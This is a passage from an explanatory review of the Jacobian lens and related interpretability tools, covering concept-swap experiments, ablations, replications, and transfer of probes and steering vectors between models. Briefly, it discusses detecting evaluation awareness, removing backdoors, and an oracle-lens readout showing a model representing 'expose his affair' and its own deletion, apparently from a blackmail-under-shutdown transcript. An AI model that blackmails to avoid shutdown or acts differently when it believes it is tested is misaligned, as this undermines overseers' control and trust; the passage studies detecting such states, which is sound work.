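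The matching answer became the most likely one in 76 trials. Doubling the size of the change raised the number to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, along with some month swaps and a few animal swaps, but no number-word swaps. In most failures the model kept its original answer. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, describes the total as meaningful evidence that the model reuses concepts, but far from perfect control over its answers.

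Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was barely active before the swap, as with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or it represents them in J-space-like directions that don't match the vectors of single tokens. If the second is true, the gradient-based idea could be right about numbers even though the J-lens found the wrong vectors for them.

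### Tasks that bypass J-space

The most informative limits come from tasks that need the same information for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues gave passages in various languages to Sonnet 4.5 without naming the language. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts at similar rates for all four tasks.

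The effects of swapping "Spanish" for "French" depended on the task. The model named French as the passage's language. Asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. A concept can therefore show up clearly in a J-lens readout even when the model doesn't use it for the task. Probes have the same limitation, and building a lens from gradients doesn't remove it.

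This experiment applied the swap only to the question's tokens. The passage was unchanged, so the model could have used the Spanish words there when continuing the text. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the J-space content at the question, but leaves open whether it depends on J-space content in the passage.

The experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the swap applied at every position. The model read a text broken into lines of a certain width and continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

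When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number instead, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties. The pattern held across eleven passages. The first-letter question shows that the model used the J-space version of the number even when it didn't have to say the number.

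The model thus has at least two ways of representing the count, and J-space contains only one of them. The other also affects the output by determining when a line ends. A gradient taken on that prompt alone would probably detect it, but averaging over many texts presumably removes it, since the number of characters in a line rarely matters for the next word. This is stronger evidence against treating J-space as a complete account of what the model uses than against gradients in general.

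Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that bypass J-space as automatic and the tasks that need it as flexible, meaning that the model must be able to use a concept in whatever operation the prompt requires. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind a new task will be, so for now the distinction mostly describes the results rather than explaining them.

### Removing J-space content

Each experiment so far changed one chosen concept. To see what J-space does in general, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position and projected them out of the activation over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any tokens already among the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying what it was about to say. They used three strengths of ablation, each covering a different range of layers.

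Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-step questions correctly, but the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. The same ablation changed its predictions on ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, the model often wrote fluent but generic text that no longer reflected details such as the topic of a medical paper or the historical setting of a speech.

Across fourteen tasks, the damage was uneven:

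| Little or no effect, even from heavy ablation | Fell well below the smaller model Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Translation and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

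Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow processing and reasoning about inferred content. A division by whether the model has to produce new words fits almost as well. Most of the tasks on the left let the model choose between options or copy words from the text, while most on the right require new words. J-lens vectors are the directions that most affect future words, so removing them should make new words harder to produce, whether or not the task involves reasoning. This also better explains why trivia questions are on the right, since they usually take a single step of recall.

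On school mathematics problems, the ablated model did substantially better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This is hard to explain if the ablation mainly damages the ability to write, because writing out the working takes many more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps do the job that J-space would otherwise do, which makes sense if J-space stores intermediate results.

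### Amplification by later layers

A model's weights also provide evidence about which directions it uses. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual unit vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. They divided this by the typical output size for random directions, so a typical random direction scores 1. J-lens vectors scored about 1 in the first third of the network, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell near the end. The directions that individual neurons write to scored about 1 throughout.

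This is weaker evidence for J-space than it looks, because averaging the Jacobian favours directions with a large, consistent effect on the output, as the post *an exploration of the j lens* points out. We should expect later layers to amplify such directions, although the definition alone doesn't imply that the next MLP will do so, or by how much. Feeding in a direction by itself is also artificial, because the MLP normally receives it mixed with everything else in the stream.

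SAE features are a useful comparison because they come from activations. The features whose directions best matched a few J-lens vectors were also strongly amplified, and in the early middle layers they scored higher than the J-lens vectors. Features in the worst-matching half of the dictionary scored close to 1. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that some dictionary entries lie closer to the directions the model uses. If so, it may be best to learn directions from activations and then use gradients to select among them.

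The result for attention heads is easier to connect to behaviour. The researchers selected the 1% of heads in these layers whose weights copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Switching these heads off reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected thought from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

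### Vectors chosen for their effect on words

The most general objection to these results is that they are circular. The J-lens picks directions for their effect on words, and nearly every test scores the model's words. The objection applies especially to the split between the J-space part and the remainder. The remainder is defined as what is left after removing the directions with the largest average effect on words, so we would expect it to have less effect on words.

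This objection weakens the naming test considerably, and Gurnee and colleagues say that a link with verbal report is expected by construction. The objection is weaker when the answer differs from the swapped concept, as when the concept is "spider" and the answer is "8", or when the concept is a number and the answer is its first letter. The definition of the J-lens doesn't imply that the model should also use the direction that makes it say "spider" to work out the number of legs.

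The remainder is a weak baseline, so comparing J-lens vectors with it can't show that they are the best available. Template vectors, which come from activations, gave about equally successful swaps on single-token concepts. The reviewer similarly concluded that the experiments are strong evidence for a kind of working memory in the model, but that the J-lens is not a canonical way to access it. Probes and SAEs might access the same memory. The reviewer also expects errors in the J-lens vectors to do more harm in interventions than in reading. Ablating an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and steering more strongly to compensate also adds more of the error.

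Several results count against the narrower objection that steering with a J-lens vector only pushes the model to say a particular token. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" in the plan gave "the morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme. The injected "lightning" vector also made the model say "lightning" when it reported a thought, but not earlier in its reply.

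The best counterexample to the objection that a vector only pushes the model towards its own token comes from an ablation experiment. Gurnee and colleagues described a country without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as the objection predicts. Ablating it in the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. If the vector only pushed towards "France", removing it could not have increased this error. The model seems to use the early representation to identify which country to avoid.

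As the reviewer points out, experiments are less convincing when the model writes a long text. If an ablation stops the model from writing one word, everything it writes afterwards may change, because it reads its own earlier words. Its final decision could then change because of the missing word rather than a change in its reasoning. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* also proposes a version of the lens that counts only later positions, which should give vectors with a weaker immediate push towards their own token.

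### Independent tests

The closest outside test of J-space so far is *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether J-space encodes who did what to whom in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. For example, "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. A linear probe on the full activation identified a noun's role with about 98% accuracy. A probe on the J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, was only 57–59% accurate, no better than one on a random subspace of the same size. The 98% accuracy did not carry over to new noun pairs, since probes trained on some pairs did worse than chance on a new pair at the same position.

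The researchers also steered with a gradient. They had the model say which of two nouns performed the action and, for each noun, averaged the gradient of its score minus the other noun's score. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing along this direction moved the answer towards the noun, and pushing the opposite way moved it away. A random direction had almost no effect. The difference of means between the two roles was unstable at the end of the sentence, and steering with it there did not move the answer.

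But this gradient is designed to change the answer, so Dawlah and colleagues checked whether the push changed how the model told the two roles apart. If the push makes "doctor" more likely by the same amount whether the doctor gave or received the treatment, it has changed the answer without changing how the model distinguishes the roles. The push did slightly change the gap between the two cases, but pushing along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence changed it about as much. So the objection about pushing tokens seems correct in this experiment.

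Ablation gave a different result. In the larger, instruction-tuned Gemma model, removing ten J-lens directions at the noun reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but the model could still recall which person matched a professional cue. Removing a random subspace of the same size caused almost no damage specific to roles. Qwen showed no such damage from the J-lens ablation, and in the smaller Gemma it also harmed recall. A probe had found almost no role information in the J-space part, yet one model needed those directions to get the roles right. Failing to decode something from a set of directions is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use them.

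The negative results call for caution because a basic check failed. Dawlah and colleagues tried an ordinary J-lens swap of one noun for another, which should have made the new noun more likely. They had required in advance a rise of at least five percentage points, but the new noun's probability rose by less than half a point in all three models. The intervention may have been too weak, because they edited a single layer, while Gurnee and colleagues usually made their swaps across a band of layers.

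A related problem with SAE features and differences of means is that steering often pushes a feature far beyond any value it takes on real text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this problem but did not test J-lens vectors. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on names unfamiliar to the model. Steering with it at the strength used in earlier research raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the name's token to a value near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it at the same token to the value reached during steering raised the share by 12 points.

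They then copied natural values between matched prompts. Installing means giving a prompt about a known name the value from a prompt about an unknown one, and removing means the reverse. The figures give the share of the normal difference in behaviour that each change accounts for:

| Representation | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature for unknown names, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Difference of means, known and unknown names, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
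| Difference of means, known and unknown names, Llama | 89% | 7% |
| 147 SAE features for singular and plural, Pythia | 95% | 95% |

In Llama, the difference of means is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but the model hardly depends on it at that position, perhaps because other components contain the same information and compensate. The last row shows that directions learned from activations can pass both tests, at least for simple grammar in a very small model. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that class averages steer better than trained probes and that SAE directions steer only to a limited degree. We would expect the first finding if averages show how a model encodes a concept and probes show only how to decode it.

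J-lens swaps meet part of the standard that Che and Li propose. At normal strength, a swap gives the activation as much "ant" as it previously had of "spider". That amount should usually be realistic, though the amount at double strength may not be. But a swap removes one concept while adding another, so a successful swap doesn't show which change mattered. Neither Che and Li nor Dawlah and colleagues compared a probe, an SAE feature and a J-lens vector for the same concept on the same questions, with each kept to values that occur on real text.

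## How much of a model the Jacobian lens covers, and how well it replicates

The swap experiments show that models use many of the directions the J-lens finds. Whether these directions count as "the features" of a model also depends on what they leave out. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding one vector at a time. They did the same with a set of random vectors, since a few vectors in any large set will fit by chance. They stopped counting when another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than another random one did.

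By this count, a typical activation in the middle layers contains about 25 J-lens vectors. These explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random vectors do, so most of the activation lies outside J-space.

The vectors can still matter to the model's output even if they account for a small share of the variance. Suppose an activation is (10a, b), where a and b are independent and have equal variance, and the model's output is b. The second entry has only about 1% of the variance but completely determines the output. The small share is a problem only if the rest of the activation also affects what the model does.

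Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right width and continued a Spanish passage without relying on the J-space content that Gurnee and colleagues changed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme example, an effect on how a model weighs evidence. The paper split the relevant activations into a J-space part of up to 25 vectors and a remainder, and the remainder carried the whole effect. When it used 25 SAE features for the split instead, both parts had some influence. J-space is therefore at most a subset of the features that models use.

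The 25 vectors also don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the J-lens's top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at once, and one or two at a single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category, which the J-lens can only express as many separate words.

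### What lies outside J-space

To see what the lens misses, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the decoder directions of SAEs, one of which had a million entries. The lens gives each direction a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens score far above the rest, the direction lies close to J-space. They measured how far the top tokens stand out with excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve, and would be about 95 if one token in 100 scored 10 and the others scored 0.

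An entry for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of the dictionary, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. An entry for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation had a kurtosis of 0.5, and one for the variable in a loop that counts down had 0.3. Most entries with low scores similarly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

Even at the best layer, only about 15% of the dictionary passed the threshold, leaving out entries that mainly promote the next token. Much of what J-space omits may therefore matter little to someone looking for a model's plans or beliefs. But the test can only detect concepts that a few single tokens can name. An entry for "prompt injection", or for an idea spread over many loosely related words, might also score low even if the model uses it in reasoning.

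### The early layers

J-space is nearly empty in the first third of the network, up to about layer 38 on the scale from 0 to 100. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may not yet have computed any concepts the model could put into words, or that the averaged Jacobian may miss such concepts because so many layers lie between them and the output.

One of their experiments suggests that the model's processing changes at this depth. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this on the full activation without using the J-lens, so the change isn't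 an artefact of the lens.

But the early layers do contain some concepts. In the same experiment, when the input was a single country instead of a blend, the J-lens showed the country's name after only a few layers. The R-lens, which changes the rules of the backward pass, detects much more in the early layers. On the word "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5 (counting layers one by one), while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. On "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan", the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens shows it at layer 20.

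The post *R-lens* calls the idea that early layers contain nothing to find "clearly false". That seems right for facts closely tied to a word or name, as in these examples, but the model may still need more layers to reach conclusions that take several steps. The geometry of the J-lens is also consistent with a fault in the method. Its vectors in the early layers lie close to a small subspace, which gives the lens few ways to distinguish tokens.

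The fault may not matter much for detecting a concept, because most concepts that the R-lens finds early show up later in the J-lens. It matters more for working out when the model first computed something.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors for "black" and "hole" but none for "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that "black hole" and "black coffee" begin with the same token, and that adding the vectors of the separate tokens would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

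The concepts the lens can find therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen models have single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that these tokens appear in the J-lens on ambiguous text, for example after a line that could be either prose or verse. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. The outside reviewer suspects that other models represent the same thing but have no single token that would reveal it.

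The template lens can handle longer words, but someone has to list them in advance. Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens removes this requirement. They trained one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template vector. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train another model, the oracle, to generate phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward increases with how much of the activation a nonnegative sum of the phrases' vectors can reproduce.

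On Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained 31% of the whitened variance on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the J-lens figure, which is about a third as large, because the two come from different models and because whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1. A method that reproduces only the second explains 1% of the ordinary variance but 50% of the whitened variance.

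The oracle lens's phrases are often more informative than single tokens. On the transcript where the J-lens showed only "black", the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and". At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, it produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", whereas the model's continuations at that point gave only an ordinary time. The oracle lens requires training two extra models, while the J-lens requires no training.

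### An approximation to something else

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that J-lens vectors are exactly the directions the model uses. Their best evidence against an exact match comes from the amplification experiment. In some layers, the next MLP amplified the 1% of SAE features closest to J-space more than it amplified the J-lens vectors.

If an MLP multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, a vector 30 degrees away from that direction grows by a factor of only 8.7. So if J-lens vectors were the directions the MLP amplifies most, it would amplify nearby vectors less. It amplifies some of them more, so the J-lens vectors probably differ slightly from the most amplified directions. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because each J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token.

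The comparison is a little unfair to the J-lens, however, because it compares a selected 1% of SAE features with a sample of all J-lens vectors. That sample presumably includes many vectors for word fragments that the model rarely uses, which would lower the typical score even if the vectors for common words were exactly right.

Saying that a concept is "in" J-space can mean either that it ranks highly in the J-lens readout or that its vector has a positive coefficient when one rebuilds the activation from a few J-lens vectors. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two measures, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. Many zeros are inevitable because the reconstruction uses only a few of the many tokens in the vocabulary. But a researcher who sees "spider" in a readout can't assume that "spider" belongs to the activation's J-space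 component.

### Replications on other models

The most important replication is on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer's team, which received a draft of the paper from Anthropic before publication, reproduced the core claims with a J-lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer was not fully convinced by the structural findings (including layer range, capacity and amplification) and suspected that some may not generalise to other models. *A Bag of Concepts?* later found that a noun swap had almost no effect on the same model, but it edited only one layer.

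*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lens and R-lens files for eight models, so other researchers can now check more models without fitting a lens themselves.

*JLence*, a personal code repository, reports tests on four smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, much as it did in Claude.

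The same swap should not change answers to questions about Germany. It didn't in Qwen2.5 7B, but it made Gemma 2 9B name Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 0.72. The vector that the swap removed seems to have represented something closer to "European country" than to "France".

*JLence* did not reproduce the finding that models need J-space for some tasks and not for others. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language in which the model continued a passage, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had gone on writing Spanish. The repository also compared removing 40 J-space directions from Gemma 2 9B with removing 40 random ones:

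| Directions removed | Fall in multi-step reasoning | Fall in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

*JLence* counts this as a failure because both removals damaged reasoning about equally. But the J-space removal hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, and the random removal did the opposite, so the table arguably shows some of the original pattern. *JLence* also used a cruder method, removing the same 40 directions everywhere, while Gurnee and colleagues chose the ten most active vectors at each position. *JLence* suggests that the separation may appear only in larger models.

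*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that training, as well as model size, can affect what the J-lens shows. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers several times, the J-lens showed the language of a passage more reliably when the task required it. This difference disappeared in a version fine-tuned for reasoning, which made that version more like Sonnet 4.5, where the language's name appeared at similar rates in all four tasks. The paper presents the result as tentative because it comes from a single condition.

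### The failure on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The remaining layer counted as a win for the J-lens, but the two were nearly tied there, with ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

The comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. This part of the result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-lens worst at predicting Claude's next token. The order differs in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, where *JLence* found that the J-lens matched the model's next token more often than the logit lens did, for example 10.7% of the time against 2.7% at layer 19.

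Another part of the GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss because it scored both lenses on tokens up to five positions ahead, where averaging over future positions should help the J-lens. At the one layer tested in GPT-2 small, the J-lens still did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats of log-probability. A uniform guess over all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of only 10.8 nats, and any lens would have a substantial loss when predicting text that far ahead. The J-lens was therefore almost certainly doing worse than a uniform guess, which means it assigned high probability to the wrong tokens. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

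The test did not include questions with a hidden intermediate concept, which is where the J-lens does best on larger models. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct. Still, the result is a good reason to check that the method works on a small model before relying on it there.

### Detecting evaluation awareness

A practical use of the J-lens also transferred poorly at first. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for whether Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test. The score is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared the score with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that needs more compute and describes an activation in sentences. The score separated positions that the NLA had flagged from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853.

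*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried the same score on another model, where the task was to predict whether the model would emit a particular marker. It also tried a score based on a longer list of words:

| Prompts | Two-word score | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

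The two-word score was close to chance on three of the four sets, and the longer list did better on all of them. Much of the failure therefore came from the choice of words and not from the lens. Anyone using the J-lens as a detector has to guess which words a model associates with a concept, and words that work for one model may not work for another.

### Compared with dictionaries

Dictionaries reproduce far more of the activation than the Jacobian lens does. For example, the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 reproduce 89% of the variance. But many dictionary entries are hard to use because they change with the random seed or have unreliable labels.

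A dictionary can reproduce a model's activations well without responding to changes in input as the model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested this on transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It measured the cosine similarity between each transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, taken over all entries of the two matrices. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Features that closely matched single neurons accounted for nearly all of it, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

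Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with SAEs more directly by giving each to an AI agent that investigates transcripts. The agent assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It did modestly better with the J-lens than with an SAE on four claims and worse on one. On four of the six transcripts, it did nearly as well with the J-lens as with an NLA, even though the correct answers came from findings from the NLA.

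One of the failures involved a user who wrote in English and received a reply in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before the first cultural hint, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, so the agent rejected the claim. Either the J-lens missed the information or the NLA was wrong, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Eighteen claims are too few to rank the methods, but they suggest that explaining more of the variance doesn't by itself make a method more useful to an auditor. The reviewer expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones.

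## How probes, steering vectors and dictionaries transfer between models

Most of the evidence so far concerns directions found in one model with one method. Such a direction could be an accident of that model's training or a by-product of the method. Both are less likely if the direction also works in a model trained from different starting weights, so several groups have tried using a probe, steering vector or dictionary from one model in another.

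Transfer could also save developers from having to find new steering vectors for every model, if it worked reliably. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models for two safety tasks: removing a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and refusing harmful requests.

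But a direction can transfer even if neither model uses it, because models trained on similar text learn many of the same correlations. The truth probe described earlier, which mostly measured whether an answer followed instructions, would probably transfer to a second model and rank answers wrongly there for the same reason. A steering vector that transfers is stronger evidence that the models use the direction, because it has to change what the second model's later layers do.

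### Fitting a map between two models

Two models may have residual streams of different sizes, and even if the sizes match, the same concept will usually lie along different directions. To connect models A and B, a researcher runs the same texts through both, records the activations at one layer of each, and fits a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Least squares finds the matrix M with the smallest squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries. Murphy and Brostow carry J-lens vectors with a rotation, which is more restrictive because it must preserve lengths and angles. *PRISM* (2026) first reduces each model's activations to their leading principal components, then fits the ridge map between those. This makes the problem smaller, but it could lose a direction that varies little but matters to the output.

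If an affine map with matrix M takes model A's activations to model B's, a steering vector δ from A becomes Mδ in B. The map's offset drops out because a steering vector is a change in the activation. A probe needs a map in the opposite direction. If a matrix N maps B's activations into A's coordinates, the researcher can apply A's probe w to N h_B, which is the same as applying Nᵀw directly to h_B.

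These rules match the earlier ones for a change of basis, where doubling the first entry turned the written direction (1, 1) into (2, 1) but the gradient (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). For a rotation, the two rules give the same vector. Transferring an SAE requires both rules, because its encoder directions work like probes and its decoder directions work like steering vectors.

The last step is to test the transferred probe, vector or dictionary on new examples and compare it with one made for model B itself. The text used to fit the map affects how much we can learn from this test. If that text has nothing to do with the concept, a transferred direction can work only when both models relate the concept to everything else in a similar way.

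### The same model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so both versions begin with the same coordinates and researchers often don't need a map between them. Kissane and colleagues reported in a 2024 post that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and its chat version (cited in Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*).

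Steering directions can fail to transfer between models that share an origin. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, used 470 test items to study directions for cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect. They compared instruction-tuned models with related models trained to reason at length, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A direction that controlled the instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to the reasoning model. However, they steered with a probe direction, which is often a poor choice even within one model. They also added it continuously, which may have a different effect on a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

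Researchers can also train one dictionary on both models at once instead of transferring a finished one. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, computes a single list of coefficients from both models' activations on the same text. Each dictionary entry has one decoder vector per model. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the entry counts as shared. When researchers compare a base model with its chat version, an entry whose base-model vector has almost zero length appears to represent a concept that is new in the chat model.

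The usual sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look new. It multiplies each coefficient by the combined length of the entry's two decoder vectors. Suppose both models represent a concept, with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount r of the concept in one model, its cost for that model is

(strength − r)² + λr

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at r = 1.5 for the chat model and r = 0 for the base model. The entry then has no decoder vector for the base model, even though that model represents the concept.

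The penalty can also split a shared concept into two entries. It is the same for one entry with two decoder vectors as for two entries with one decoder vector each, so training does not favour the shared entry. Minder and colleagues described both artefacts in 2025 and found that they were less common when a limit on the number of active entries replaced the penalty. The limit favours the shared entry because it counts as one active entry instead of two.

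Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. A universal SAE, a related method, computes coefficients from one model's activation at a time and is trained to reconstruct the activations of every model in the group from them. This is a stricter test of whether a feature is shared, because information from one model has to predict the others. But both methods are trained to reconstruct activations, so a shared entry shows that two models' activations vary together on the same texts, which could happen even if neither model uses the correlation.

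### Another size in the same family

Models of different sizes in one family usually learn from much the same data, but their residual streams differ in width, so moving a direction from one model to another requires a map. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports that a ridge map between Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters explained 84% of the variance in activations, although the models' weights aligned only weakly.

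The most detailed study is by Chen and colleagues, who used pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. For each pair, they trained a map between the models' activations in each direction on ordinary web text, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. They tested the maps by model stitching, which means running the early layers of one model, mapping the resulting activation into the other model, and running that model's later layers.

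GPT-2 small has a next-token loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77 (lower is better). Mapping activations from small into medium and running medium's later layers on them gave a loss of 3.08, so medium's later layers did no better than small's own later layers. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone. The smaller model may not have computed some of the information that the larger model's later layers depend on.

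Dictionaries explained much less of the variance when Chen and colleagues moved them to the larger model without further training. Across the three pairs, the original SAEs left 11–21% of the variance unexplained, and the transferred ones left 39–52%. Part of this loss is unavoidable because GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's has 1,024, so a dictionary from small can only read and write within a 768-dimensional part of medium's space.

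The transferred dictionaries were still a good starting point for training. An SAE for the larger Pythia model that was initialized from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute, including the compute used for the map. Many of the transferred entries must therefore have pointed in roughly the right directions.

Linear probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and transferred to the larger one without retraining was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Probes built from a few SAE features also worked on most of the datasets, but did poorly on the programming-language and human-language ones until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the same transferred features.

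The results for steering varied more. Chen and colleagues used differences of means to make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in one of 20 other languages. These are some of their results for the 9B model:

| Language | Answers in that language, own vector | Answers in that language, vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
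| French | 9% | 69% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the map. This suggests that some of the failures come from the map. The 9B model's own vector for Greek works very well, so the model has a suitable direction, but the map was fitted on mostly English text, which provides little information about where that direction is. Similarly, vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors on prompts with special chat tokens, which don't occur in web text.

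In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the carried vector did far better than the receiver's own, so the receiver's own vector is not an upper limit on steering. If a study reports that a carried vector has 90% of the effect of the receiver's own, both vectors could still steer poorly.

Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic SAE features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed features that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. To measure transfer, they multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, and correlated the results between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly,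 possibly because larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific concepts.

In one case, a feature kept its function after transfer. An SAE feature in GPT-2 small effectively switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the start-of-text marker. The transferred feature did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, though it also seemed to activate attention elsewhere. Transfer studies rarely include this kind of evidence, which most directly shows whether both models use a direction.

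Maps between models can also be fitted without middle-layer activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between two models' unembedding matrices and uses it to transfer steering vectors, such as ones that reduce toxic text, between models in the same family (Llama 3 or GPT-2). Transferring a whole intermediate result may be harder. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried and failed to transfer a useful reasoning step from one Pythia model to another through a linear map.

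### Different families

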